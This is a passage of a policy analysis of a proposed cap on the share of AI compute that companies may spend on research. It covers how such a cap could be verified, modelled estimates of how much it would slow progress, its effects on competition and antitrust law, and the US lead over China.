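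Suppose a company uses 200,000 H100-equivalents for reinforcement learning, of which 150,000 write and grade attempts and 50,000 adjust the weights. A device that separated training from inference perfectly would detect only a quarter of this research, because the other 150,000 would look much like chips serving customers. Kimpson's sensor has this limitation too, since it counts inference as permitted work whatever its purpose.

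Serving customers and reinforcement learning differ mainly in who requests the text and where it goes. An auditor inside the company can check which account made a request and whether the output enters a training dataset. An inspector who sees only power use, or a proof that some approved model ran, cannot check either. Network monitors may show that text left the data centre, but not whether a real customer requested it.

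The resemblance matters less if all training is forbidden, because practice attempts do not change a model's weights unless some other chip trains on them. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes methods for showing that chips run only inference from permitted models. These methods could support a coordinated pause on training if combined with measures to find undeclared computing. Under a 20% cap, a company may legally use some of its chips for training, so evidence that the other 80% run only inference would not rule out that they contribute to that training.

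Lui says that checking whether permitted training stays within agreed limits is arguably more demanding, and warns against relying too heavily on inference-only methods. That warning is especially important for a research cap, because checking one requires either good access to the company's own records or a much better technical way to follow what happens to a model's output.

Limits on the connections between chips might help under a stricter rule. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes several measures, any one of which would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. One is to re-run outputs so that monitored traffic has almost no room for undeclared data. The paper's guess is that companies would need at least a year to develop algorithms that worked under these limits, if they could do so at all, assuming AI is not already doing research very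 quickly.

### Auditing a company and inspecting a rival state

These technical gaps are less serious under domestic law. A government can give auditors the right to enter data centres, read code and question staff, and it can punish people who lie to them. Auditors can then check whether a set of chips serves customers by looking at the software and the accounts. The most important steps for a cap within one country are therefore fairly ordinary: complete chip records, legal access and auditors who do not depend on the company for their income. The two sides would still dispute how to classify computing use, but they could argue from the same evidence.

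A treaty between the United States and China would be harder to enforce. Each government would worry that foreign inspectors might steal models or learn how to attack its data centres. Either government could order its own staff to help deceive inspectors, so interviews and company records would be much less reliable. Even an inspector standing beside a server cannot tell what it is calculating without special tools.

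Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem for decades. As Lawfare explains, one side can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct without showing the data. A country might use this method to prove what its declared chips had done without revealing its models. It would still have to convince the other side that it had declared all its chips.

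Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* cites nuclear agreements as a precedent, because verification technology let rival states cooperate without relying on trust alone. AI chips are harder to monitor in one respect, because the same chip can do permitted or forbidden work, whereas a nuclear programme usually needs specialised plants and materials.

Another difficulty is that detecting a violation could take several days, which Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues could be too slow if AI were improving very rapidly. The writer, who is not a verification expert, also expects reliable detection to be very difficult when millions of expert-level AI systems could search for weaknesses in it. These objections apply more strongly to a treaty that governments negotiate late than to a domestic cap that starts before AI can do such work.

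Governments could make an agreement easier by paying for the research now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that investment in verification can affect which agreements are politically possible later. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed the available methods at a meeting in May (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026), but the methods are not yet ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville), who is not an expert in the field, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres serve customers again.

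## How much would a cap slow AI progress?

A cap takes chips away from the work that improves models, so it should slow a developer down. The size of the slowdown is much harder to estimate, because a developer can make up for some of the lost chips with better ideas, more help from AI and a larger total supply of chips.

### How chips become better models

A developer with more research compute can train larger models or train them for longer. It can also find better algorithms sooner by running more experiments at once and more of the AI agents that design and program them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes these additional experiments and AI researchers as the way extra compute speeds up AI research.

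METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, each doubling of training compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor. The paper also estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of the same ability by a factor of about 3.5 each year.

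The return on experiments is less predictable because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Most estimates of a cap's effect therefore start from a simple equation.

### A simple model of the slowdown

Suppose the rate of algorithmic progress is

*k* × *C*^*a* × *L*^*b*

where *C* is research compute, *L* is research labour by people and AI, and *k* is a constant. Tadepalli uses a version by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which *a* is 0.45 and *b* is 0.55. With those values, doubling a company's research compute while its labour stays the same speeds up algorithmic progress by 37%.

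In Dean and Larsen's example, the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%, a 3.3-fold cut. Algorithmic progress then slows by a factor of 3.3^*a*, which is 1.67 if *a* is 0.43 and 1.82 if it is 0.5. A year's worth of progress would therefore take between 20 and 22 months.

These exponents are educated guesses, because nobody has measured what happens when a frontier developer loses most of its research chips. The 0.43 comes from survey answers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and 0.5 is a round number that gives compute and labour equal weight. The same cut would slow progress by a factor of 1.4 if *a* were 0.3, and by a factor of 2.3 if it were 0.7. These estimates also assume that a single exponent holds for such a large cut.

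A cap should slow research more once AI does most of it. The calculation holds labour fixed, but AI agents run on the same chips as experiments. If agents did all the research and the company had to run 3.3 times fewer of them, the exponents on labour and computing power would both apply. Because these add up to one, progress would slow by the full factor of 3.3. In practice the company would shut down its least useful agents first. If useful labour grew only with the square root of the number of agents, progress would slow by a factor of about 2.4.

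For now, a company could probably meet a cap without cutting the computing power its AI agents use. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If an H100-equivalent costs $1.95 an hour, that usage requires at most about 50 of them running all day. A thousand such researchers would need about 50,000, or 3% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The heaviest users may need far more than the median, but a cap today would mainly reduce experiments and training.

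The equation also leaves out training runs. Suppose these grow threefold each year along with the fleet, while algorithms improve 3.5-fold. Together, these gains are equivalent to a 10.5-fold increase in training compute every year. A company that had to make its next run 3.3 times smaller would lose about six months of progress at once, and slower algorithmic research would add to that loss over time.

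A company could avoid the immediate loss by keeping its largest training run at full size. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. If the same share held for a company with 660,000 H100-equivalents in research, it could keep 66,000 on its next model under a 20% cap and have 134,000 left for everything else, down from 594,000. The next model would arrive on time, but the cap would affect later ones.

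This may explain a disagreement about timing. elifland and romeo expect a cap to slow companies immediately, but Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, expects limits on research to slow progress only in the medium to long term. Calero's separate limit on single training runs would stop companies from protecting the next model in this way.

### How fleet growth limits the delay

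If a company's chip fleet triples every year, and the company may use only 20% of it for research, it will have as many research chips 13 months after the cap begins as it had before. This growth limits how long a fixed share can delay progress.

Suppose the company's research fleet has been tripling every year. The cap cuts it to the size it was 13 months earlier, and it then continues to triple every year. The company still has its current staff and every algorithm it discovered in those 13 months, so it should progress at least as fast as it would have with the fleet and knowledge it had 13 months earlier. It should therefore reach each later milestone no more than 13 months late.

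The table applies this reasoning to several possible caps, for a company that initially uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. The slowdown factors are based on values of *a* from 0.43 to 0.5, with labour held fixed.

| Cap | Cut in research compute | Slowdown in algorithmic progress | Longest delay, fleet triples every year | Longest delay, fleet doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
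| 50% | 1.3-fold | 1.13 to 1.15 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 33% | 2-fold | 1.35 to 1.41 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 20% | 3.3-fold | 1.67 to 1.82 | 13 months | 10 months |
| 15% | 4.4-fold | 1.89 to 2.10 | 16 months | 13 months |
| 5% | 13.2-fold | 3.0 to 3.6 | 28 months | 22 months |

The delay could be longer if fleets grew more slowly. If they only doubled every year, a 20% cap would delay progress by at most 21 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow because larger clusters take longer to plan and build. A cap might slow it further. Calero suggests that a long slowdown would reduce demand for chips and so hold back progress in hardware. But a company that used more of its chips to serve paying customers would have more money to buy new ones.

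### Falling shares and absolute caps

Regulators could prevent the regrowth by lowering the share over time or by fixing the amount of research compute. The next table assumes that *a* is 0.45, labour is constant, and a fleet of one million H100-equivalents triples every year. The percentages are rates of algorithmic progress relative to the rate just before the cap.

| Rule | Research compute at the start (H100-equivalents) | After one year | After two years |
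|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 660,000 (100%) | 1,980,000 (164%) | 5,940,000 (269%) |
| Fixed 20% share | 200,000 (58%) | 600,000 (96%) | 1,800,000 (157%) |
| 20% share that halves every year | 200,000 (58%) | 300,000 (70%) | 450,000 (84%) |
| Absolute cap | 200,000 (58%) | 200,000 (58%) | 200,000 (58%) |

These percentages are probably too high for later years, since researchers usually find the easiest ideas first, but they are too low if AI labour grows quickly. The comparison between the rules is more reliable than any single figure. Under a fixed share, research is nearly back to its old speed within a year, while an absolute cap keeps it slower.

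*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* suggests an even larger difference between a fixed share and an absolute cap. In its model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. A fixed share reduces compute once and then lets it grow at the old rate, while an absolute cap stops its growth, so progress would eventually stall. This conclusion assumes that algorithms need ever more compute to improve, and it would be wrong if AI agents could keep finding better algorithms with the same chips.

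Officials could use SB 27's quarterly reviews to get the same result as an absolute cap. To hold research at 200,000 H100-equivalents in a fleet that triples every year, they would have to cut the share by about a quarter at each review, from 20% to 15% after three months, 6.7% after a year and 2.2% after two years.

### AI Futures Project's projections

If a company starts out using 66% of its computing power for research and training, a 15% cap could delay its progress by at most 13 to 16 months at recent rates of fleet growth. Dean and Larsen's estimate of about a year's delay from a cap starting in January 2027 is therefore plausible, but close to the most that a fixed 15% share could achieve. If a company used a 6% auditing error to run 210,000 H100-equivalents on research instead of 150,000, the 16-month limit would fall to about 12 and a half months.

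Any estimate of delay also needs a forecast of what would happen without a cap. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the group's forecasts that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They made these forecasts in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full simulation, the AI Futures Model, gives a median of February 2027, counting only runs that match METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic. These dates differ by more than the year of delay a cap might gain. If February is right, SB 27's cap would start after the milestone it was meant to delay.

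The simulation's recent record is another reason for caution. METR's findings imply that by November 2026, the use of AI had sped up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the simulation. Lifland and colleagues have several explanations but reached no firm conclusion. A simulation that was this wrong about the speed of research may also be wrong about how much a cap would reduce it.

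AI Futures Project also modelled its August proposal, which would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety once AI has fully automated coding. The group used Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median settings and published the results as curves, without stating how long the delay would be. Starting earlier would delay the automation of coding further but do less to lengthen the transition that follows it.

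The simple equation gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. If a company used half of its compute for capabilities research and fell to the effective 10% that the group assumed, algorithmic progress would slow by a factor of 2.0 to 2.2. With a fleet that triples every year, the longest delay would be about 18 months. The transition from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months in the group's example, would then take up to three years.

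Lifland and colleagues optimistically hope to gain a year from SB 27, but that year includes the effect of the waiting period as well as the cap. Nobody can calculate the effect of the cap alone because its percentage is still blank.

All of these estimates treat a company as if it worked alone. Calero points out that companies also learn from published research and from each other, so limits on each company may not be enough to slow the whole field.

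### Are chips or researchers in shorter supply?

A cap would slow AI progress more if research is limited by a shortage of chips than if it is limited by a shortage of people to devise and program experiments. Until recently, both were scarce. AI agents have now made labour much cheaper, and the evidence on how this has affected research is mixed.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the full report. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

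In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) writes that staff informally reported AI had made researchers twelve times as productive. In Greenblatt's version of the equation, twelve times as much labour with the same chips would speed up algorithmic progress almost fourfold. METR's estimate for overall progress is far lower. Perhaps the staff overrate their tools, or a shortage of chips limits research more than the equation assumes. O'Shei favours the second explanation, because a team that writes and debugs an experiment in hours instead of days still has to wait for time on a cluster. That would strengthen the case for a cap. But most of the evidence METR found most informative is redacted from its public report, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

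Tadepalli's argument that much of the speedup came from extra chips also supports a cap. Under Greenblatt's equation, if a company had doubled its speed with about 2.2 times as many research chips as it would have had on its earlier trend, half of the gain would have come from compute. Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this equation.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how AI companies divided their spending between research compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period, while wages changed little. If researchers and chips could not replace each other, companies would have spent a growing share of their budgets on staff to keep labour from becoming the bottleneck. They did not, which suggests that a company with too few chips can compensate by using more labour.

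But Whitfill and Wu got the opposite result when they measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest models. Those experiments had become more expensive, and the data suggested that companies need chips and labour together. The right measure depends on how often researchers have to test an idea at full scale. If small tests are usually enough, a capped company could partly compensate with more labour, though any AI labour would use part of the same research allowance.

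Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a shortage of chips would not stop AI from rapidly improving its own algorithms until late in the process. The dispute is partly about another equation, which economists use when two inputs cannot fully replace each other:

(½*C*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

If *ρ* is −0.4, for example, compute is a severe bottleneck, and even unlimited AI labour could speed up research only 5.7 times with today's chips. But the equation treats both inputs alike, so a similar limit would apply to computing power. Unlimited modern chips could then have made AI research at a 1960 laboratory only 5.7 times faster, which is hard to believe. Compute is therefore probably less of a bottleneck over the long run than such a low value of *ρ* implies. It could be more of one in the short run, because a company that loses most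 of its chips in a single month has much less time to adapt.

According to OpenAI's data, AI agents are making research labour more plentiful. In October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. As agents take on more of this work, waiting for chips should account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

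OpenAI's pretraining loss is harder to interpret. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Ordinary growth in training runs cannot explain this, so better methods probably account for much of it. OpenAI's researchers may have needed a large amount of compute to find those methods. By the end of 2025, they had more compute for research than the company's whole fleet had provided a year earlier. If they didn't need it, the faster fall could be evidence that ideas matter more than chips and that a cap would do less to slow progress.

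MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) produce useful models with few chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two companies together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But MiniMax and Zhipu can train on the outputs of stronger models and copy methods that others paid to discover, so their progress is weak evidence of how fast the leaders would advance with a tenth of the chips.

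### Progress that needs few chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how much computation its inventors needed and how powerful their hardware was. Half of the improvements would have been possible even under a limit of eight H100s. Among those that needed substantial resources, the requirement doubled each year.

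A company with a research allowance of 200,000 H100-equivalents could run 25,000 experiments of that size at the same time. A cap on the share would therefore make very few individual ideas impossible to test, but it would reduce how many ideas the company could try, and how many it could try at large scale. Barnett's list also covers only ideas that worked, while a company uses computing power on the ones that fail too.

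Large-scale tests matter because some ideas look useless in small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 method that saves memory when a model generates text. It made little difference to the small models of the time but became very valuable as models grew. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, helped at every size. A capped company would probably keep finding improvements that help models of every size, but miss or postpone more of those that mainly help large ones.

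Engineers can also get more out of an existing model by giving it better tools and instructions, or by reducing the computation it needs to run. If they halve the computation that each research experiment and agent needs, 200,000 chips can do the work that used to take 400,000, and a cap based on the number of chips would not account for the difference.

Companies could also prepare before a cap begins. SB 27's cap would start almost four months after the bill's introduction. A company that used 200,000 H100-equivalents to generate training data during that time would store as much computation as a 20% cap on a fleet of one million would allow for all research over the next four months. Pretraining text keeps its value fairly well, but practice attempts for reinforcement learning lose value faster because a model learns best from its own recent mistakes. Counting stored data toward the cap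 in the month a company trains on it, as with customer conversations, would discourage stockpiling.

### When a cap ends

If a cap ended, a company could move many of its chips from customers back to research within days.

Suppose a fleet of one million H100-equivalents triples every year and the cap ends after two years. Under a fixed 20% share, research compute could then jump from 1.8 million to 5.94 million H100-equivalents, and algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of 1.7. Under an absolute cap of 200,000, research compute could jump almost 30-fold, and progress would speed up by a factor of 4.6. The absolute cap delays progress much more while it lasts, but lifting it is more dangerous.

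Forethought calls such a stock of chips "dry tinder" in its criticism of AI Futures Project's plan for a treaty between the United States and China. The treaty would pause AI software just before an intelligence explosion while both countries built huge amounts of compute. The chips could help with safety research, but if the treaty collapsed, the explosion would be much faster than if there had been no treaty. A research cap would create the same danger on a smaller scale if a court suddenly struck it down or a new governor abandoned it.

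A surge cancels the delay only if the company catches up completely. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate and society keeps all the time it gained. In the other, companies quickly return to an underlying curve of progress. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two, and suggests investigating where by asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done a training run of the same size in 2018.

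AI progress should catch up less after a research cap than after a pause in large training runs, because a cap also slows the search for new methods. Companies would still have to do the missing research once the cap ended, though that might not take long with far more chips and better AI agents.

Calero adds that a growing overhang makes a limit harder to enforce, because each year it becomes cheaper to reach the forbidden level and the reward for breaking the rule increases. He would therefore let the cap rise slowly. Regulators could also end a cap gradually. If they raised a 20% share by a tenth of its current value each month, it would return to 66% in a little over a year, and they could stop raising it if something went wrong.

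### How to test the estimates

The best evidence would be how fast AI progresses when research compute stays flat while AI agents keep improving. If progress kept accelerating, labour would be the scarcer input and a cap would gain little time. If progress soon levelled off, compute would be the bottleneck, and the more optimistic estimates of how much time a cap would gain would be closer to the truth.

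A developer could find out sooner with an experiment. It could choose half of its research teams at random and cut their compute by 70% for three months, without changing their staff or agents. It would then compare how much each group had reduced the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. If *a* is 0.45, the teams with less compute should progress about 1.7 times more slowly. A slowdown factor near 1.3 would suggest that *a* is about 0.2, and a factor of 2.6 would suggest about 0.8. The teams would have to keep their discoveries from each other until the end, and three months may be too short to judge ideas that help only in large models.

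Monthly compute reports would give weaker evidence, because companies choose how to use their chips and may add more when they expect a breakthrough. The reports could still help if several companies came under the same cap on the same day. A company that had to move 46% of its fleet out of research should slow down more than one that had to move 5%. If their relative rates of improvement stayed the same for a year, a cap would slow progress much less than its supporters expect.

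## What would a cap do to competition between companies and with China?

A research cap would force some companies to cut a far larger share of their research than others, depending mainly on how many customers they have. Chinese developers would face no limit.

### Three developers under a 20% cap

Suppose two developers each have one million H100-equivalents, but one has more demand than it can serve and the other has few customers. A third developer has only 60,000 and uses 50,000 of them for research. At $1.95 an hour, that research compute costs about $850 million a year, so with a modest payroll the company stays below SB 27's spending threshold. The table assumes that idle chips do not count towards the total.

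| Developer | Research before the cap (H100-equivalents) | Research under the cap | Serving customers under the cap | Spare chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy demand | 500,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| Few customers | 800,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 750,000 |
| Below the threshold | 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The developer with few customers can find work for only 200,000 chips outside research. Those have to make up 80% of the chips it uses, so it can use only 50,000 for research. It loses 94% of its research compute, while the developer with heavy demand loses 60%.

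The small developer loses no research compute, and its gap with both of the other companies narrows. Before the cap, it had a tenth of the research compute of the company with heavy demand. Under the cap, it has a quarter. If research speed grows with compute to the power of 0.45, the larger company's extra compute made its research 2.8 times as fast as the small developer's before the cap and makes it 1.9 times as fast afterwards.

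But the small developer has almost no room to grow. If it raised its research to 70,000 chips and still served customers with 10,000, it would cross the threshold, and the cap would then allow it only 2,500 chips for research. To keep its original 50,000 research chips, it would need 200,000 chips serving customers, 20 times as many as it has. Exempting a fixed amount of research at every company would remove this sudden drop in the research allowed.

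### Renting out spare chips

The example above uses invented figures, but companies with more chips than their customers need already behave much as it suggests. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has changed its business model to rent some of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's deal covers Colossus 1 and part of a second site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. If all of that paid for Colossus 1, the rate would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The real rate is lower because the price also covers part of Colossus 2, but Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

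SpaceX made these deals without a cap. A cap would probably lead to more of them, since chips that a company may not use for research and has no customers for earn nothing until it rents them out. In the example, the developer with few customers could earn nearly $13 billion a year by renting its 750,000 spare chips to the developer with heavy demand. If the second developer found customers for 600,000 of them, it could use the other 150,000 for research. It would then have 350,000 research chips, seven times as many as the first.

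A company with spare compute might prefer to find its own customers rather than rent the compute out. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift more of its compute from research to inference. Leicht also notes that a cynic might say Meta would be giving up little, because it is generally better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Meta can also put AI into apps that billions of people already use, which a newcomer with rich investors but no product can't do.

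### More capacity now, slower improvement later

Customers of the busiest companies would gain first. At the end of 2025, a 20% cap would have raised the compute serving customers by about 60% at OpenAI and doubled it at Anthropic, if all the released chips had been used to serve customers. Customers would probably have bought much of this capacity. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026 and considers demand from these two companies the most likely cause. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter.

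Nobody has observed how prices respond to a research cap, so any figure is a guess. If customers bought 1.5% more for every 1% that prices fell, OpenAI would have to cut its prices by about 27% to sell 60% more. If customers were twice as responsive, a cut of about 15% would be enough. A company that already turns customers away could sell some of its new capacity without cutting prices.

The benefit might not last, because the research that makes models cheaper to run would also count towards the cap. Suppose better methods would otherwise cut the cost of an answer of a given quality to a third each year. Reducing OpenAI's research share from 50% to 20% would slow this progress by a factor of about 1.5, so the cost would fall by only about half each year. On these assumptions, the 27% discount would disappear in about ten months. After that, customers would pay more than they would without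 the cap, and those who needed a better model would still be waiting for it.

### Buying chips to enlarge the allowance

Under a 20% cap, a company can add one research chip for every four it adds for customers. If revenue from those four covers their cost, the research chip costs $1.95 an hour, the same as without a cap. If the company has to sell the customer chips' output at a quarter below cost, it loses $1.95 an hour on them, which doubles the effective cost of the research chip to $3.90 an hour.

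The leading companies might well pay double to protect their frontier research, even if that meant selling at a loss. Low prices would be good for customers in the short run but would hurt businesses that make their money by running open models (models whose weights anyone can download). These businesses have no frontier research to protect, so they have no reason to sell at a loss. A cap could therefore hurt small companies that the law does not cover.

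A cap's direct effect on data centres would probably be small. At the end of 2025, a 20% cap would have freed about one million H100-equivalents at OpenAI and Anthropic together, or 6 to 8% of those operating worldwide. Even if nobody had wanted them, the surplus would have equalled only three or four weeks of growth in the world's supply, which was tripling every year.

Investors' expectations matter more. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, this spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their fleets annually. That would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. If a cap delayed AI that could do this, it would also delay investment in new chips, so fleets and the research allowances that depend on them would grow more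 slowly.

### Does a cap protect the largest companies?

As Mowshowitz points out, SB 27's main restrictions would not burden today's startups, but David Sacks worries about the companies a law will cover later. In October he said that a different bill, a federal draft written by Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The draft classes models above 1e25 FLOP as frontier models. SB 27 uses the same figure, but its $1 billion spending condition will keep most startups out for years.

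A fixed spending threshold creates a different problem for small developers. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so after a year the small developer in the example could run about 65,000 research chips for the same money. If the company with heavy demand tripled its fleet, its research allowance would grow from 200,000 chips to 600,000. It would then have about nine times as many research chips as the small developer, up from four times when the cap began and close to its lead before the cap. The small developer would have to catch up quickly or find many customers.

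Among the companies the law covers, a cap would help those that already have customers. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose research compute but gain revenue, and they might rent chips from weaker competitors. Second-tier companies that have built large fleets of chips in the hope of overtaking the leaders with a better model, such as SpaceXAI, would be most likely to lose. Customers would also have less reason to switch, because better models would appear less often. The cap would therefore protect some incumbents, but mainly from rivals that are also very large.

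### Could companies agree on a cap themselves?

If two equal competitors both cut their research, they keep the same relative position, but if only one does, it falls behind. In a note on voluntary agreements about risk, AI Futures Project compares the companies' situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Assessments that every company trusted could let them reduce risks step by step, but the arrangement would be fragile because any company could leave and restart the race.

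Frequent reports would make cheating less rewarding. Suppose two companies each cut their research from 500,000 chips to 200,000, and one secretly returns to 500,000. Its research would be about 1.5 times as fast as its competitor's. If accurate reports came out every two weeks, the cheating company would gain about a week of progress before the other found out and responded. With quarterly reports, it would gain more than six weeks. An agreement would therefore depend on verified disclosures like those Lifland proposes.

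Companies would still have to agree on the size of the cap. A 20% cap would force a company with few customers to give up nearly all of its research, so it would be unlikely to sign. It might agree to cut its current research by the same percentage as every other company, but then every company would want to do as much research as possible before its baseline was measured.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Violators can face criminal penalties, and businesses and customers harmed by the agreement can sue for three times their losses. An agreement to do less research can fall under this law even if it does not mention prices. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In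 2021 European competition authorities fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

AI companies would have a more sympathetic motive than the carmakers, since they would be restricting research to prevent harm, but that may not protect them in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement on research shares might have a better chance, though not a certain one, because companies would still compete on price and service and a court might weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

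Some routes carry less legal risk:

- A company can limit its own research without consulting its competitors. A public offer to do so if they follow is riskier, because regulators may treat it as an invitation to collude.
- Companies can lobby together for a law, which the courts protect.
- They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. A favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits.
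- The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for some voluntary agreements that the federal government sponsors for national defence. The government would have to decide that AI pacing qualifies.

A cap imposed by law avoids most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), when it upheld Berkeley's rent controls against an antitrust challenge. Sacks's objection to letting AI companies "form a cartel" is therefore a weak argument against SB 27, though a good one against a private agreement.

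### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead China by about four to eight months in capabilities. Sacks, who disagrees with the group about most AI policy, puts the lead at six to nine months. Yet the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered.

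These two estimates imply a rough figure for how much of China's progress depends on American work. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers now advance as fast as American ones. If the American lead is six months, and Chinese developers would need twelve months to make that progress alone, they would be moving at half their present speed, and American work would account for half of China's progress. The share would be a third with a lead of eight months and two thirds with a lead of four. The figure is inferred from the group's estimates, not measured, and it does not separate distillation from copied algorithms or theft.

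Anthropic also treats distillation, along with access to chips, as a main reason Chinese companies might catch up. In its more worrying scenario for 2028, the United States fails to close loopholes in its export controls and Chinese companies reach the frontier. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would benefit from the restrictions it recommends.

The American lead in chips is much larger than the lead in models. Parrack estimated in October 2026 that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Older estimates are similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of just over six to one.

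This lead depends partly on export controls. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC gets fewer working chips from its process than the leading manufacturers do, and that the chips perform worse. SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to catch up fully, and only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make them. The group expects SMIC to still be behind in 2027 and 2028, and China to rely partly on smuggled chips.

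### How a cap would change the lead

Supporters of a cap argue that slowing the progress of American models would also slow the companies that copy them. The table shows how much this could matter, assuming a six-month lead. It compares a case where half of China's progress rises and falls with America's to one where none of it does.

| American progress | Time for China to catch up if half its progress depends on American work | Time if none does |
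|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 24 months | 12 months |
| Two-thirds speed | 36 months | 18 months |

In each row of the middle column, the United States is twelve months behind its original schedule when China draws level. After three years at two-thirds speed, for example, American developers have made two years of progress. A cap therefore uses up the lead more slowly than a halt does, but the total delay is the same. The one-year delay that Dean and Larsen expect from a 15% cap would use up the entire lead. To keep half of it, the United States would have to limit the delay to about six months.

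The table leaves out theft, which could suddenly end the American lead. AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so if they race ahead, China might obtain superhuman AI right after they build it. Slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Parrack makes the same argument. The argument holds only if companies use the time to improve their security, which a cap does not require.

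Parrack adds that a steadier pace might delay companies less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. But a company under a cap could be just as careless with its remaining experiments, so this is a better argument for safety rules than for a limit on research compute.

A cap might also make distillation easier. American companies would have more capacity to sell and might charge less for it, so Chinese developers could collect more outputs for the same money. But those outputs would come from weaker models than American companies would otherwise have built, which would limit how capable the copied models could become. Stricter checks on customers and rules about who may rent spare chips would help.

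### If China pooled its chips

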